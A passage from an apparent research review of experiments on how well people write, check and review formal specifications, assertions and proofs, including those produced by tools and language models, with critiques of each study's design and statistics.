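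Like today's reviewers, the Daikon groups started from machine-written annotations that were often false. With the smallest set of test inputs, only 37 to 65% of Daikon's proposals were correct, depending on the program. Yet the participants' final annotations were 98% correct on the two easier programs and 88% correct on the queue, with no significant difference between the groups. ESC/Java reported which annotations it could not verify, so participants didn't have to spot the false ones themselves. A true but incomplete annotation produces no such report unless something else in the proof needs the missing part.

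Nimmer and Ernst also counted the true properties that participants stated beyond the minimum ESC/Java needed. People with Daikon's best output stated 1.75 times the minimum, and people with Houdini or no tool stated 1.25 times. This count comes closer to measuring whether a specification is complete, but it still compares the specification with what the checker needs rather than with what the program is for.

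Counting only accepted programs can also undercount good work. Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, had ten students write two short programs, one with each of two tools. With KeY, a verifier for Java, students wrote the program first and verified it afterwards. With CorC, they built the program from its specification in small steps that the tool could check one at a time. One program had to find the position of the largest number in an array, and the other had to compute a quotient and remainder without using division. Students had 30 minutes for each.

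| | Correct programs | Verified programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KeY | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CorC | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

CorC did slightly better than KeY on verifier acceptance, but KeY did twice as well on whether the code was correct. Most of the correct programs failed to verify because the students had not found strong enough loop invariants, and some students rewrote a correct program up to ten times when only the invariant needed fixing.

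Neither column could show a missed specification flaw, because the researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions. They did this because both methods need a specification, and differences between the students' specifications would have made the programs hard to compare. The choice was sensible for comparing two tools, but it removed the one step where a mistake can get past the verifier.

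A more recent experiment did include a flawed specification. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, asked 25 programmers to repair nine faulty programs in the language Eiffel within two hours. Ten could consult an AI model, GPT-4o mini, and 15 could not. A repair counted as correct if the verifier AutoProof accepted it. Huang and colleagues prefer this to testing, which can miss errors, but add that it establishes correctness only with respect to the given specification. The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong repairs, and nobody with AI solved the hardest task. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the groups were small.

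One of the nine bugs was a precondition in a clock program that allowed the hour to be set to 24. AutoProof could detect it because another condition in the program required the hour to be between 0 and 23. If that condition had also allowed 24, there would have been no contradiction to detect. A verifier exposes a specification flaw only when another part of the formal text conflicts with the flawed part or depends on it.

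### Practice, carry-over and small groups

To avoid practice effects, ter Beek and Ferrari suggest giving each tool to different people. But people who can use a verifier are hard to recruit, so researchers often choose a crossover design instead.

In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) ran a crossover experiment with 14 master's students. Each student had 30 minutes for each of two Dafny problems, one about a queue and one about a search tree, and had ChatGPT for only one of them. The researchers balanced which problem came with ChatGPT and whether students had it for their first or second problem.

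The students averaged 17.39 points out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it, a gain of 8.03 points (95% confidence interval 4.59 to 11.47). All 14 passed with ChatGPT, and five passed without it. The paper's text gives the gain as 5.04 points, but that number matches the t statistic implied by the interval, not the difference between the averages.

Balancing the order in which students have ChatGPT cancels out the effect of practice. Suppose ChatGPT adds g points to the score on a problem, and practice adds p points to the score on the second problem. Students who have ChatGPT first score g − p points more with it than without it, and students who have it second score g + p points more. With equal numbers in each order, the average difference is g.

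Averaging the two differences does not cancel carry-over. If using ChatGPT on the first problem changes a student's unaided score on the second by k points, the first difference becomes g − p − k, the second stays at g + p, and their average is g − k/2. The value of k is positive if students learn some Dafny from ChatGPT's answers, and negative if they get used to leaving the work to it. For example, if students learn enough from ChatGPT to score two points more unaided on the second problem, the experiment understates ChatGPT's benefit by one point.

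Nimmer and Ernst tested whether participants improved with practice and whether the first treatment affected the second result. Excluding the queue program, participants averaged 49 minutes on their first program and 43 on their second, which suggests some practice effect (p = 0.08, within their chosen threshold of 0.10). They found no significant effect of the first treatment on the second result. With 14 students, the same check for carry-over would compare two groups of about seven different people, so only a very large effect could be distinguished from differences in skill.

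Small samples also make it hard to show that two tasks are equally difficult. Carreira and colleagues found no significant difference between scores on the queue and tree problems, and took this as support for their design. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −7.58 to 4.06 points, so one problem could have been more than seven points harder than the other, nearly as much as the effect of ChatGPT. Balancing protects the comparison better than this test does, because a difference in difficulty largely cancels out when about half the students solve each problem with ChatGPT.

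Runge and colleagues lost some of that protection by accident. Their students' choice of computer determined their group, and six ended up in one group and four in the other. As a result, six of the ten CorC programs were for the largest-number task, compared with four of the ten KeY programs. If the tools made no difference, but 80% of students got the quotient task right and 40% got the largest-number task right, KeY would average 6.4 correct programs and CorC 5.6. Runge and colleagues thought the imbalance unimportant because they still had ten results for each tool. It could hardly explain a gap of eight to four, but it could decide the result of an experiment with a smaller effect.

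Separate groups avoid carry-over, but dropouts can make randomly assigned groups differ. Huang and colleagues mentioned only program verification in their invitation, so that nobody would volunteer because of an opinion about AI, and randomly assigned the 29 volunteers to groups. Four volunteers never took part, all of them in the AI group. If dropping out had nothing to do with the group, the chance of that was about 4%. The researchers believe it was bad luck, and it may have been, but instructions to use AI may also have put some people off. In that case, the ten who remained in the AI group would differ from the other group in more than their access to a model.

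### Judging the specification by hand

To count specification flaws against a participant, researchers can read the specifications themselves, as Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) did in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*. The study had seven participants, all with at least a basic knowledge of Lean. The participants received six mathematical problems with proofs in ordinary language, and had to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. They worked on three problems in a week without AI tools and three in a week when they could use any AI tools they liked. The order of the two weeks was random.

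Three experienced Lean users from the research team graded the 42 attempts, counting an attempt as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct result by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The estimate allows for differences between participants and between problems, and the differences between problems were larger. No participant solved the geometry problem, with or without AI.

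One attempt shows why reading the statement matters. The problem was to find all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning all whole numbers x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2, such as 2, 7 and 12. The participant stated and proved that every solution has this form, but left out the converse, that every number of this form is a solution. The marker found nothing wrong with the half that was there but marked the attempt as incorrect, although it would have counted as a success in a tally of accepted proofs.

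Hand marking has its own weaknesses. Only one person marked each attempt, so we don't know how often a second marker would have disagreed, and experienced readers miss flaws, as they did in the Annals theorems. The result also doesn't separate wrong statements from unfinished proofs. Some attempts failed because parts of the proof were missing, so the gain of 0.30 may owe little to better statements. The size of the gain is also out of date, since the participants worked in mid-2025, before coding agents became common.

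Carreira and colleagues divided each student's solution into steps and marked the specification steps separately from the implementation steps. Each problem had two parts. In one, students wrote a program from a given precondition and postcondition. In the other, they wrote both the specification and the program from a description in ordinary language.

| Average score out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT | Gain |
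| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification supplied | 19.52 | 9.90 | 9.62 |
| Specification to be written | 15.26 | 8.82 | 6.44 |

ChatGPT helped less when students had to write the specification as well as the implementation. In that part of the experiment, students with ChatGPT scored 2.92 points lower on specification than on implementation, after the researchers removed one outlier. Carreira and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students wrote specifications for the B-method, a technique for refining abstract models into programs. Access to ChatGPT did not make those specifications more correct, and students who relied on it less did better, perhaps because stronger students needed it less. Both experiments suggest that judging AI assistance by finished programs can overstate how much it helps with specifications.

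The marks did not always match the verifier's result. One student using ChatGPT scored 19 out of 20 for a solution that Dafny did not accept. A marker can give credit for nearly right work and take marks off for a postcondition that verifies but is too weak.

Even so, a low specification mark doesn't show that a student overlooked a flaw, because a student who notices a faulty postcondition from ChatGPT but runs out of time to fix it also loses marks. Half the students said they trusted ChatGPT's answers, two of them because Dafny could check its suggestions. That is a good reason when the researchers have supplied the specification, but a poor one when ChatGPT has also written the postcondition.

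### Turning the intention into tests

Having the verifier check the specification against examples is a compromise between verifier acceptance and hand marking. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a crossover experiment with seven master's students. The students had to add the missing preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to six Dafny programs, three with an AI assistant and three by hand. To succeed, they had to get Dafny to accept both the program and a set of test calls.

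These tests work because Dafny uses only a method's precondition and postcondition to verify a call, not the code inside the method. For example, one test calls a method that returns the position of a value in an array, or −1 if the value is absent. The test searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 and asserts that the answer is 1, counting positions from 0. If the postcondition is so weak that it also allows −2, the program still verifies, because it never returns −2. But Dafny can no longer prove from the postcondition that the answer is 1, so the test fails.

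Students succeeded in 85.7% of their attempts with the assistant and 42.1% without it, and the average time fell from 11.1 to 6.2 minutes. The first figure is 18 of 21 attempts. The second matches 8 of 19 but no whole number out of 21, so it seems to leave out two unaided attempts. The gap would still be large whatever the results of those two attempts.

Tests like this can miss a postcondition that is too strong, because a stronger postcondition makes the assertion easier to prove. For example, the description of the search method allows any matching position, so a test that searches the same array for 3 should accept either 0 or 3. A postcondition that requires the first match passes this test. The tests also miss a precondition that allows too many inputs, because they only call the method with inputs it should handle.

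Faria and colleagues found such cases when they compared AI-generated specifications for 110 programs with expert versions. Four of the AI-generated specifications were not equivalent to the expert ones. One had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions that were too weak, although the programs handled the extra inputs safely. The researchers could catch all four by adding statements that Dafny should fail to prove. In the search example, one such statement is that the answer for 3 must be 0. If Dafny proves it, the postcondition is too strong.

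The students in this experiment could see both kinds of tests while they worked. When a postcondition was too weak, Dafny reported the failed test, and the student only had to work out the repair. The same kinds of tests would be a good way to score reviewers in an experiment on whether people notice such flaws, but researchers would have to hide the tests and run them only after the reviewers had submitted their verdicts.

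### Reviewing instead of writing

In all six of these experiments, the participants wrote or repaired something.

| Experiment | People | Source of the specification | Test of success | Would a missed specification flaw lower the score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nimmer and Ernst | 41 | Participants, some starting from Daikon's output | No warnings from ESC/Java | Only if it causes a warning |
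| Runge and colleagues | 10 | Researchers | Correct code; acceptance by the tool | No, the specification was fixed |
| Huang and colleagues | 25 | Researchers | Acceptance by AutoProof | Only if AutoProof can detect it |
| Carreira and colleagues | 14 | Researchers for half the tasks, students for the rest | Marks given by hand | Yes, where students wrote it |
| Collins and colleagues | 7 | Participants | Lean users read the statement and proof | Yes, if the marker notices |
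| Faria and colleagues | 7 | Students, with or without AI | Dafny accepts the program and the tests | Yes, if a test covers it |

Reviewing finished work is a different task, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. Hentschel (2016), in *Integrating Symbolic Execution, Debugging and Verification*, ran two experiments that come closer to testing review. Both tested a debugger that displays all the paths a program can take, whereas an ordinary debugger follows one run at a time.

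In the first, people reviewed up to six short Java programs, half with the new debugger and half without. Hentschel recruited them from engineers at Bosch and through mailing lists for formal methods users. Comments in each program described what it should do. One program looked up a value by age and returned the wrong one for anybody over 35. Another returned y in a case where it should have returned x. The participants answered set questions about each program, and the debugger made their reviews significantly more effective. The answer key came from the intended behavior described in the comments, so scoring did not involve the verifier. The same procedure would work for formal specifications accompanied by descriptions in ordinary language.

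Hentschel's scoring tries to account for guessing. For questions with several right answers, he subtracted the number of wrong options ticked from the number of right ones ticked. He then divided a positive result by the number of right options available, and a zero or negative result by the number of wrong ones. This discourages ticking every option, which scores −0.5 on a question with two right options and four wrong ones.

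A separate score combined correctness with confidence. A right answer earned 2 points if the participant was sure and 1 if it was an educated guess, and a wrong answer lost the same amounts. If the participant was unsure, a right answer lost a point and a wrong one earned a point. The score rewards people for knowing when they are wrong, but it mixes self-knowledge with skill. Someone who got every answer wrong and was always unsure would score the same as someone who got every answer right by educated guesses.

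The fixed questions make detection harder to measure. In the second experiment, participants examined four unfinished KeY proofs and had to say why each had failed, choosing from a list that included every part of the formal specification. They could use the list as a guide to where to look. Because none of the proofs was finished, a participant who always answered "not verified" would get that question right every time, and the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate.

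Of the 32 people who started, 21 completed the second experiment. They answered more questions correctly with the new debugger than with KeY's usual display, although those with at least two years' experience of KeY did better with the display they knew. Three one-sided tests of the overall difference gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.048. Two-sided tests, which also allow for the possibility that the debugger worsened performance, would roughly double those values, raising them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

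One of the four proofs failed because of a specification flaw. A program for withdrawing money called a second method to check whether the withdrawal was allowed, but that method's postcondition didn't describe its result, so KeY could not prove that the withdrawal worked as specified. Of the people using KeY's display, 90% recognised that the proof was unfinished, but only 40% recognised that the postcondition of the withdrawal could fail. Everybody using the debugger recognised both. If no other code had depended on the second method, KeY could have verified it with its empty postcondition, and the participants would have seen a finished proof.

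## Experiments in which people judge machine-generated specifications

People who build tools for generating specifications often ask users to rate the results. In the user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), a generator based on language models, 17 students rated specifications for 14 functions on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave the generated specifications about the same marks as the reference ones. These ratings can't show whether the students would have noticed a flaw, because someone who overlooks a flaw also gives a high mark.

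Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at papers on *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. They found 25 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. None of the 25 included a test of the claim on people.

A few research groups have shown people specifications with known flaws and counted how many they caught. In most of these experiments, people were worse at rejecting flawed specifications than at accepting sound ones.

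### Properties inferred from test runs

In Nimmer and Ernst's experiment, a checker flagged which of Daikon's proposed properties it could not verify. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked people to find the false ones without a checker. The researchers analysed the answers of 30 students (11 graduate, 19 undergraduate) at two South Korean universities. Each student worked on one Java class: a stack, a matrix or a polynomial function. To get to know the code, they first spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five properties of their own. They then went through a printout of the class with 84 to 127 properties from Daikon, marking each property as correct or incorrect, or leaving it blank.

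The students could assume that the program worked as intended, so a property was incorrect if the program could violate it. To build the answer key, the researchers tried to violate each property with 100,000 random test inputs and then with a purpose-built test program that ran for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then examined the properties that had passed both tests.

| Class | Students | Incorrect properties caught | Correct properties rejected | d′ | c |
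| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack | Graduates | 55.5% | 9.1% | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Matrix | Graduates | 73.9% | 24.1% | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| Polynomial | Graduates | 46.1% | 28.6% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Stack | Undergraduates | 41.4% | 25.5% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Matrix | Undergraduates | 60.1% | 31.0% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Polynomial | Undergraduates | 54.7% | 31.7% | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The percentages are averages over students and leave out blanks. The last two columns show sensitivity and bias calculated from those averages, and they are rough because each row covers only three to seven students.

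On average, the students missed between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect properties, depending on the class and the university. The paper gives two different maximums for the share of correct properties they wrongly rejected, 31.7% in the abstract and 39.8% in the introduction. The averages support 31.7%, not 39.8%.

Staats and colleagues expected people to do better on correct properties than on incorrect ones, and participants did at both universities (p = 0.038 and p = 0.004). The researchers did not expect participants to reject so many correct properties. They thought a reader would either find a real counterexample or accept the property, and would rarely invent a false counterexample.

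They then tested whether the length of the property, the operators in it, or the students' grades and programming experience predicted the mistakes, and found no correlation above 0.3. Yet the mistakes weren't just random, because for most of the classes, the students who got the hard properties right tended to do well overall.

The properties that more than 80% of students misjudged usually failed only in some odd case. For example, the stack has a method that returns the top element, or `null` (Java's value for "nothing") if the stack is empty. Daikon generated the property that the result is `null` exactly when the stack is empty. This is false because a user can push `null` onto the stack, and then the method returns `null` even though the stack isn't empty. Another property was that a newly built matrix contains the same elements as the array it was built from. It fails because the function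 that compares the two arrays returns `false` when both are `null`. This is the same kind of flaw as a bad definition of "permutation".

### Assertions written by language models

Fourteen years later, Kaufman and Murali found a similar gap with assertions from language models. Programmers gave the right answer for 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. About two-thirds of the 86 programmers were professional developers. The study used 26 short Python functions, each with a correct and an incorrect assertion. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds of comment, and each programmer judged ten of the 260 resulting combinations.

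The gap was widest for `common`, the function that lists shared elements, where 92% were right about the correct assertion and 10% about the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion is

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's output. The assertion selects each element of the first list that is also in the second list and occurs once in the output, sorts the selected elements, and requires the output to equal the result. The `count` condition counts repeats in the output, not in the first list, so it doesn't remove the first list's duplicates, although it looks as if it does. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right output is [1], but the assertion selects the 1 twice and rejects [1] because it doesn't equal [1, 1].

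The flaw that only 18% caught in the assertion for `has_close_elements` also involves repeated values. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the assertion should exclude pairs with equal positions, but the language model that wrote it excluded pairs with equal values. A list that contains 2.0 twice has two numbers closer than the threshold, but the assertion rejects the correct answer.

Programmers who caught a flaw took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed one took 97. On correct assertions, they took about as long when they were right (103 seconds) as when they were wrong (108). None of Kaufman and Murali's measures of experience predicted accuracy.

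These results are exploratory, because Kaufman and Murali had preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) only their hypotheses about comments. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions early in the analysis and then added the other questions, including the think-aloud study. Exploratory findings deserve some suspicion, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a striking one. The gap is more reliable than most such findings, since it is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Staats and colleagues had already predicted and found it. The findings about particular kinds of assertion are less reliable, because Kaufman and Murali tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They found, for example, that programmers did better on assertions with type checks or arithmetic equalities and somewhat worse on those with an "if … then".

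The think-aloud study, in which ten programmers judged five assertions each and made 11 mistakes, gives some idea of how people go wrong. Many of the programmers compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This worked well for `any_int`, where one programmer saw at once that nothing in the incorrect assertion required the numbers to be integers. It probably works less well for `common`, where every clause seems to match part of the description and the error is in how the clauses combine. In 12 of the 50 judgements, the programmers relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, and seven of the 11 mistakes were among those 12.

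### Specifications that allow too much

The incorrect specifications in both experiments are too strong, a flaw that a failed proof would usually reveal. Most flaws that get past a proof checker are in specifications that are too weak and allow something they shouldn't.

Kaufman and Murali have a little evidence on this kind of flaw, because they also asked how completely each assertion described the function. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect, and they conclude that developers have an intuitive grasp of completeness. But the correlation was only 0.18, and a reviewer with so weak a sense of completeness would miss many gaps.

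Siu and colleagues tested the problem more directly, using specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL). In STL, G[0,20] means "at every moment from 0 to 20" and F[0,20] means "at some moment from 0 to 20". Participants saw a starting position in a simple grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. For example, a specification might require a blue player to be at the flag at some moment in the first 20 steps and back home at some moment in the next 20. Many winning plans meet this specification, but so does a plan in which the blue player runs into a red player on the way, because no clause requires staying away from red.

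The 62 participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases out of a pool of 60, half of them valid, and earned 67 cents per right answer. There were three possible answers:

- valid
- invalid, because no plan can meet the specification
- invalid, because some plan that meets it loses

Participants scored 45% on average, which is better than the 33% expected from random guessing but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time.

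Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Both differences were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

However, the three answer options make the bias look bigger than it is, because a participant who rejects an invalid specification gets credit only if they also pick the right reason. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between valid and invalid, and tossed it again to choose a reason, would have no bias but would be right on 50% of the valid specifications and 25% of the invalid ones.

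*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used a similar game in which participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing, and did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The follow-up was smaller, with 55 participants judging ten cases each, so it could have missed a modest bias, but it would probably have detected one as large as in the first experiment.

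In the first experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but scores varied widely among the 13 who knew the most. Those 13 were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other participants were about an eighth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right, which is too little to help decide which verdicts to check again. In the follow-up, familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect, although only seven people rated theirs above 3 out of 5.

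### Reading a formula as something else

Some reviewers may miss flaws because they misunderstand the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL. In LTL, G means "always from now on", F means "now or later" and X means "in the next state". They started the project after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL.

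They asked students on a logic course and researchers who had used LTL to translate short formulas into English, and English into formulas.

| | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong when reading formulas | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong when writing formulas | 47% | 28% | 47% |

A common mistake was to leave out a G or to imagine one that wasn't there. For example, the requirement "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later" should be written as G(r → F(b)). Without the G, the formula covers only the first moment, so if the red light is off at the start, the blue light never has to come on. People who write r → F(b) believe that it covers every moment. A reviewer with the same belief will think the flawed formula matches the requirement and approve it, however careful or suspicious they are.

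Earlier work on Z, an older specification language, supports this. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, suggested that people reading formal descriptions make errors like those they make with logical statements in ordinary language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997), in *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, tested this for statements with "all" and "some" on computer scientists trained in Z, and Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, reports a series of such experiments. Siu and colleagues' summary of this research says that trained people often fell back on everyday shortcuts, such as treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In another study they summarise, students on a specification course correctly interpreted the symbols of Z 89% of the time,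 logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

### Translations and comments

Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They liked the text best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The text spelled out every symbol, so trouble with notation, such as forgetting what G or F means, can't explain most of the mistakes.

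Kaufman and Murali's comments were meant to help in a similar way. A language model wrote them, and the researchers classified each one by comparing it with its assertion. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, some were stricter, some were weaker, and some were stricter in some ways and weaker in others. For instance, a weaker comment on the correct assertion for `common` states that the output must be sorted and contain only shared elements, but omits that it must have no repeats.

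Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, contrary to the preregistered prediction that they would, depending on their quality. Even exact comments made no significant difference compared with no comment, although people who had them took about 20 seconds longer. Exact comments may not have helped because an exact comment on a flawed assertion repeats the flaw in English. A reader who sees that the two agree still has to notice that both differ from what the function should do.

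Weaker comments seem to have done harm. Programmers who got one were less accurate than those who got an exact comment (p = 0.037), and more confident than those who got none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). They were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those without a comment, though Kaufman and Murali present this last comparison as only anecdotal. An AI system that delivers verified code can easily add a plain-language summary of the specification. If the summary leaves out a clause, reviewers may judge the specification less accurately and be more confident in their judgment.

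### Judging examples instead of formulas

Another approach is to have reviewers think about concrete cases. Hurley and colleagues had participants in two of their three groups draw the cases themselves. Before answering "valid", these participants had to draw three plans that met the specification and won the game. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that met the specification and lost. In one of the two groups, the software blocked any plan that broke the specification.

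| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plans required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Plans required, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Plans required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Time roughly doubled, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. The experiment would have needed more people to show that a gain of four or five points was real. The scoring also worked slightly against the group with checked plans, because participants who gave up on drawing a plan had to guess, and their guesses counted as wrong.

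In the group without checking, 34% of the plans participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to meet. When the specification was invalid, participants who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn plans that met it than those who rightly rejected it. So the wrong acceptances were often based on plans that met the specification and happened to win. Some participants rejected the specification correctly but for a wrong reason, because they had drawn a losing plan that it didn't allow.

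*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that chooses examples for users because people can easily invent unhelpful ones. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into several candidate formulas, typically about four. PICK then computes concrete cases for which the candidates give different results and shows them to the user two at a time. The user says whether each case fits the description. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, and PICK eliminates any candidate with two votes against it. The process ends when one candidate has enough support or none is left.

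Suppose the user wants a pattern for dates, and one candidate allows only 30 days in January. PICK can show the user 01/31/2026. Anybody can see that this is a valid date, even people who could not have found the mistake in the pattern.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on paid online participants with some programming experience, 50 in each group. A control group saw the list of candidates and either chose one, answered that none was right, or answered that they were unsure. The other groups classified examples, with or without the candidates on the screen. Some problems were about *regular expressions* (patterns that describe sets of strings) and others were about access-control policies (rules about who may do what with which document or machine).

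| Problem | Candidates only | Examples and candidates | Examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate is right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for grading students | 46% | 68% | 66% |
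| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The figures are the share of people who ended up with the right candidate or, for the dates, with no candidate. People who classified examples did better on every problem. The difference was significant for both example groups on the strings, the dates and the accounting policy, and for only one of the groups on the clock times and the grading policy. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference on any problem.

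The dates problem is the most relevant to review because all its candidates were flawed, and a language model may well produce only flawed candidates. In the control group, 13 of 50 people correctly answered that none was right. Another 19 chose a pattern that correctly has separate rules for long months, short months and February but swaps the day limits for the long and short months, so that April gets 31 days and January only 30. None of the 13 people in the control group who said they regularly used regular expressions got both the dates and the string problem right.

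With examples, 70% and 66% of people ended up with no candidate. This could partly be because examples made people more likely to reject candidates in general. On the access-control problems, which all had a correct candidate, people who classified examples were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate. In an early pilot of the regular-expression study, a single vote removed a candidate. Prasad and colleagues raised the limit to two because so many people eliminated every candidate.

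The other three regular-expression problems limit how much this can explain. On these, people who saw both examples and candidates failed 39% of the time on average, and people who saw only examples failed 29% of the time. Even if people failed only by wrongly eliminating all the candidates, these rates are still far below 70% and 66%. So the examples did help people tell a set of bad candidates from a set that contained a good one, as far as one can judge from a single problem where all the candidates were bad.

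It is also debatable whether these people *caught* the flaw. Those who never saw the candidates only answered questions about dates, and the software identified the flaw from their answers. This hardly matters for getting correct software, but it does matter for measuring how well people review specifications, because answering such questions is a different task.

The LTL study is harder to interpret. Fifty participants, who didn't need to know any LTL, classified sequences of coloured lights for three problems. People trained in LTL had written the candidate formulas in earlier studies, including the one by Greenman and colleagues, and also served as the comparison group. The untrained participants ended up with the right formula 56% of the time, while the trained people had written a right formula 43% and 44% of the time in two earlier studies. But choosing among formulas is easier than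 writing one, and the untrained participants' advantage was significant on only one problem, in which the red light had to be on in exactly one state. The study shows that people can find the right formula without being able to read it, but it doesn't compare two ways of reviewing.

PICK must work out where two candidate specifications differ, which is possible for regular expressions and LTL but not for specifications in general. For a Lean or Dafny specification, a tool could search for differences by random testing, but it might miss some. PICK may also miss a flaw that all the candidates share, because it looks for cases on which they disagree.

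### A habit of accepting, or errors that are hard to see

There are two main explanations for why people accept so many flawed specifications. They may habitually approve whatever looks roughly right without looking hard for flaws, or they may be willing to reject a specification but unable to see what is wrong with it. Warnings or rewards might change the habit, but they won't help people who don't realize, for example, that a stack can contain `null`.

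The positive values of c are not conclusive, because a reviewer who accepts whenever they search and find nothing wrong will also have a positive c. In Staats and colleagues' experiment, 65 to 83% of the properties were correct, depending on the class and the university, so accepting when in doubt was sensible.

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be too ready to accept the work of AI systems. Their experiment can't test this because a language model wrote all the assertions, leaving no human-written ones for comparison. Trust in AI can't be the full explanation, because students in 2012 showed the same gap with properties from Daikon, which isn't an AI system.

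A general habit of accepting also fits badly with how much the results vary from item to item and with how often people rejected correct items. Most programmers rejected both assertions for `match_parens`. Programmers also rejected a quarter of all correct assertions, and students rejected up to 32% of correct properties. It seems more likely that people react to how each item looks, and that both versions of `common` look right while both versions of `match_parens` look wrong. In the follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, valid and invalid specifications were about equally hard to judge, which is another reason to doubt that the habit is universal.

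The response times fit either explanation. Programmers who missed a flaw may have answered faster because they didn't bother to look, or because they had no suspicion to confirm with an example. Their equal confidence in right and wrong verdicts fits hidden errors a little better, since programmers who approved an assertion out of laziness might feel some doubt, but those who looked and found nothing would have no reason to.

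The PICK experiments are the best evidence that errors are hard to see. Nobody told the participants to be more suspicious, yet far more of them rejected the bad date patterns once the software presented the differences as dates to classify. This isn't conclusive, because participants classifying dates were no longer judging a finished pattern, which they might have accepted out of habit.

Hidden errors probably explain more of the missed flaws than habit does, and readers probably accept by default when they find nothing wrong. A more direct test would change the reward for catching a flaw while keeping the items the same, but none of these experiments did that. If people are too willing to accept, a higher reward should make them reject more flawed and more sound items, with little change in d′. If they could see the errors but don't search hard enough, d′ should rise. If they already search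 as well as they can and the errors are beyond them, a higher reward will only make them reject more sound items.

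## Experiments in which people judge proofs

A reader who receives a theorem and its proof from an AI system may have to judge up to three things. If the proof is in ordinary mathematical language, the reader has to decide whether it is valid. If the theorem is in Lean, someone has to decide whether the formal statement matches the informal one. If the formal proof is supposed to confirm a written argument, someone has to decide whether it follows that argument or reaches the same conclusion by another route.

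Of these tasks, matching the statement is the most like reviewing verified code, because a proof checker can't do it. But most of the experimental evidence is about how people judge the validity of informal proofs, which researchers in mathematics education have studied for over twenty years. In their experiments, people read a short technical text and accept or reject it, as they do when they review a specification.

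### Students and mathematicians on the same four arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates, who made up the whole class of a proof-writing course. The students judged four arguments for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Earlier students had written all four, and only argument (b) proves the claim. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same arguments to eight mathematicians. The table shows how many people in each group of eight rejected each argument.

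| Argument | Flaw | Students, at first | Students, at the end | Mathematicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Writes odd numbers as 3n + 1 and doesn't establish the odd case | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| (b) | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
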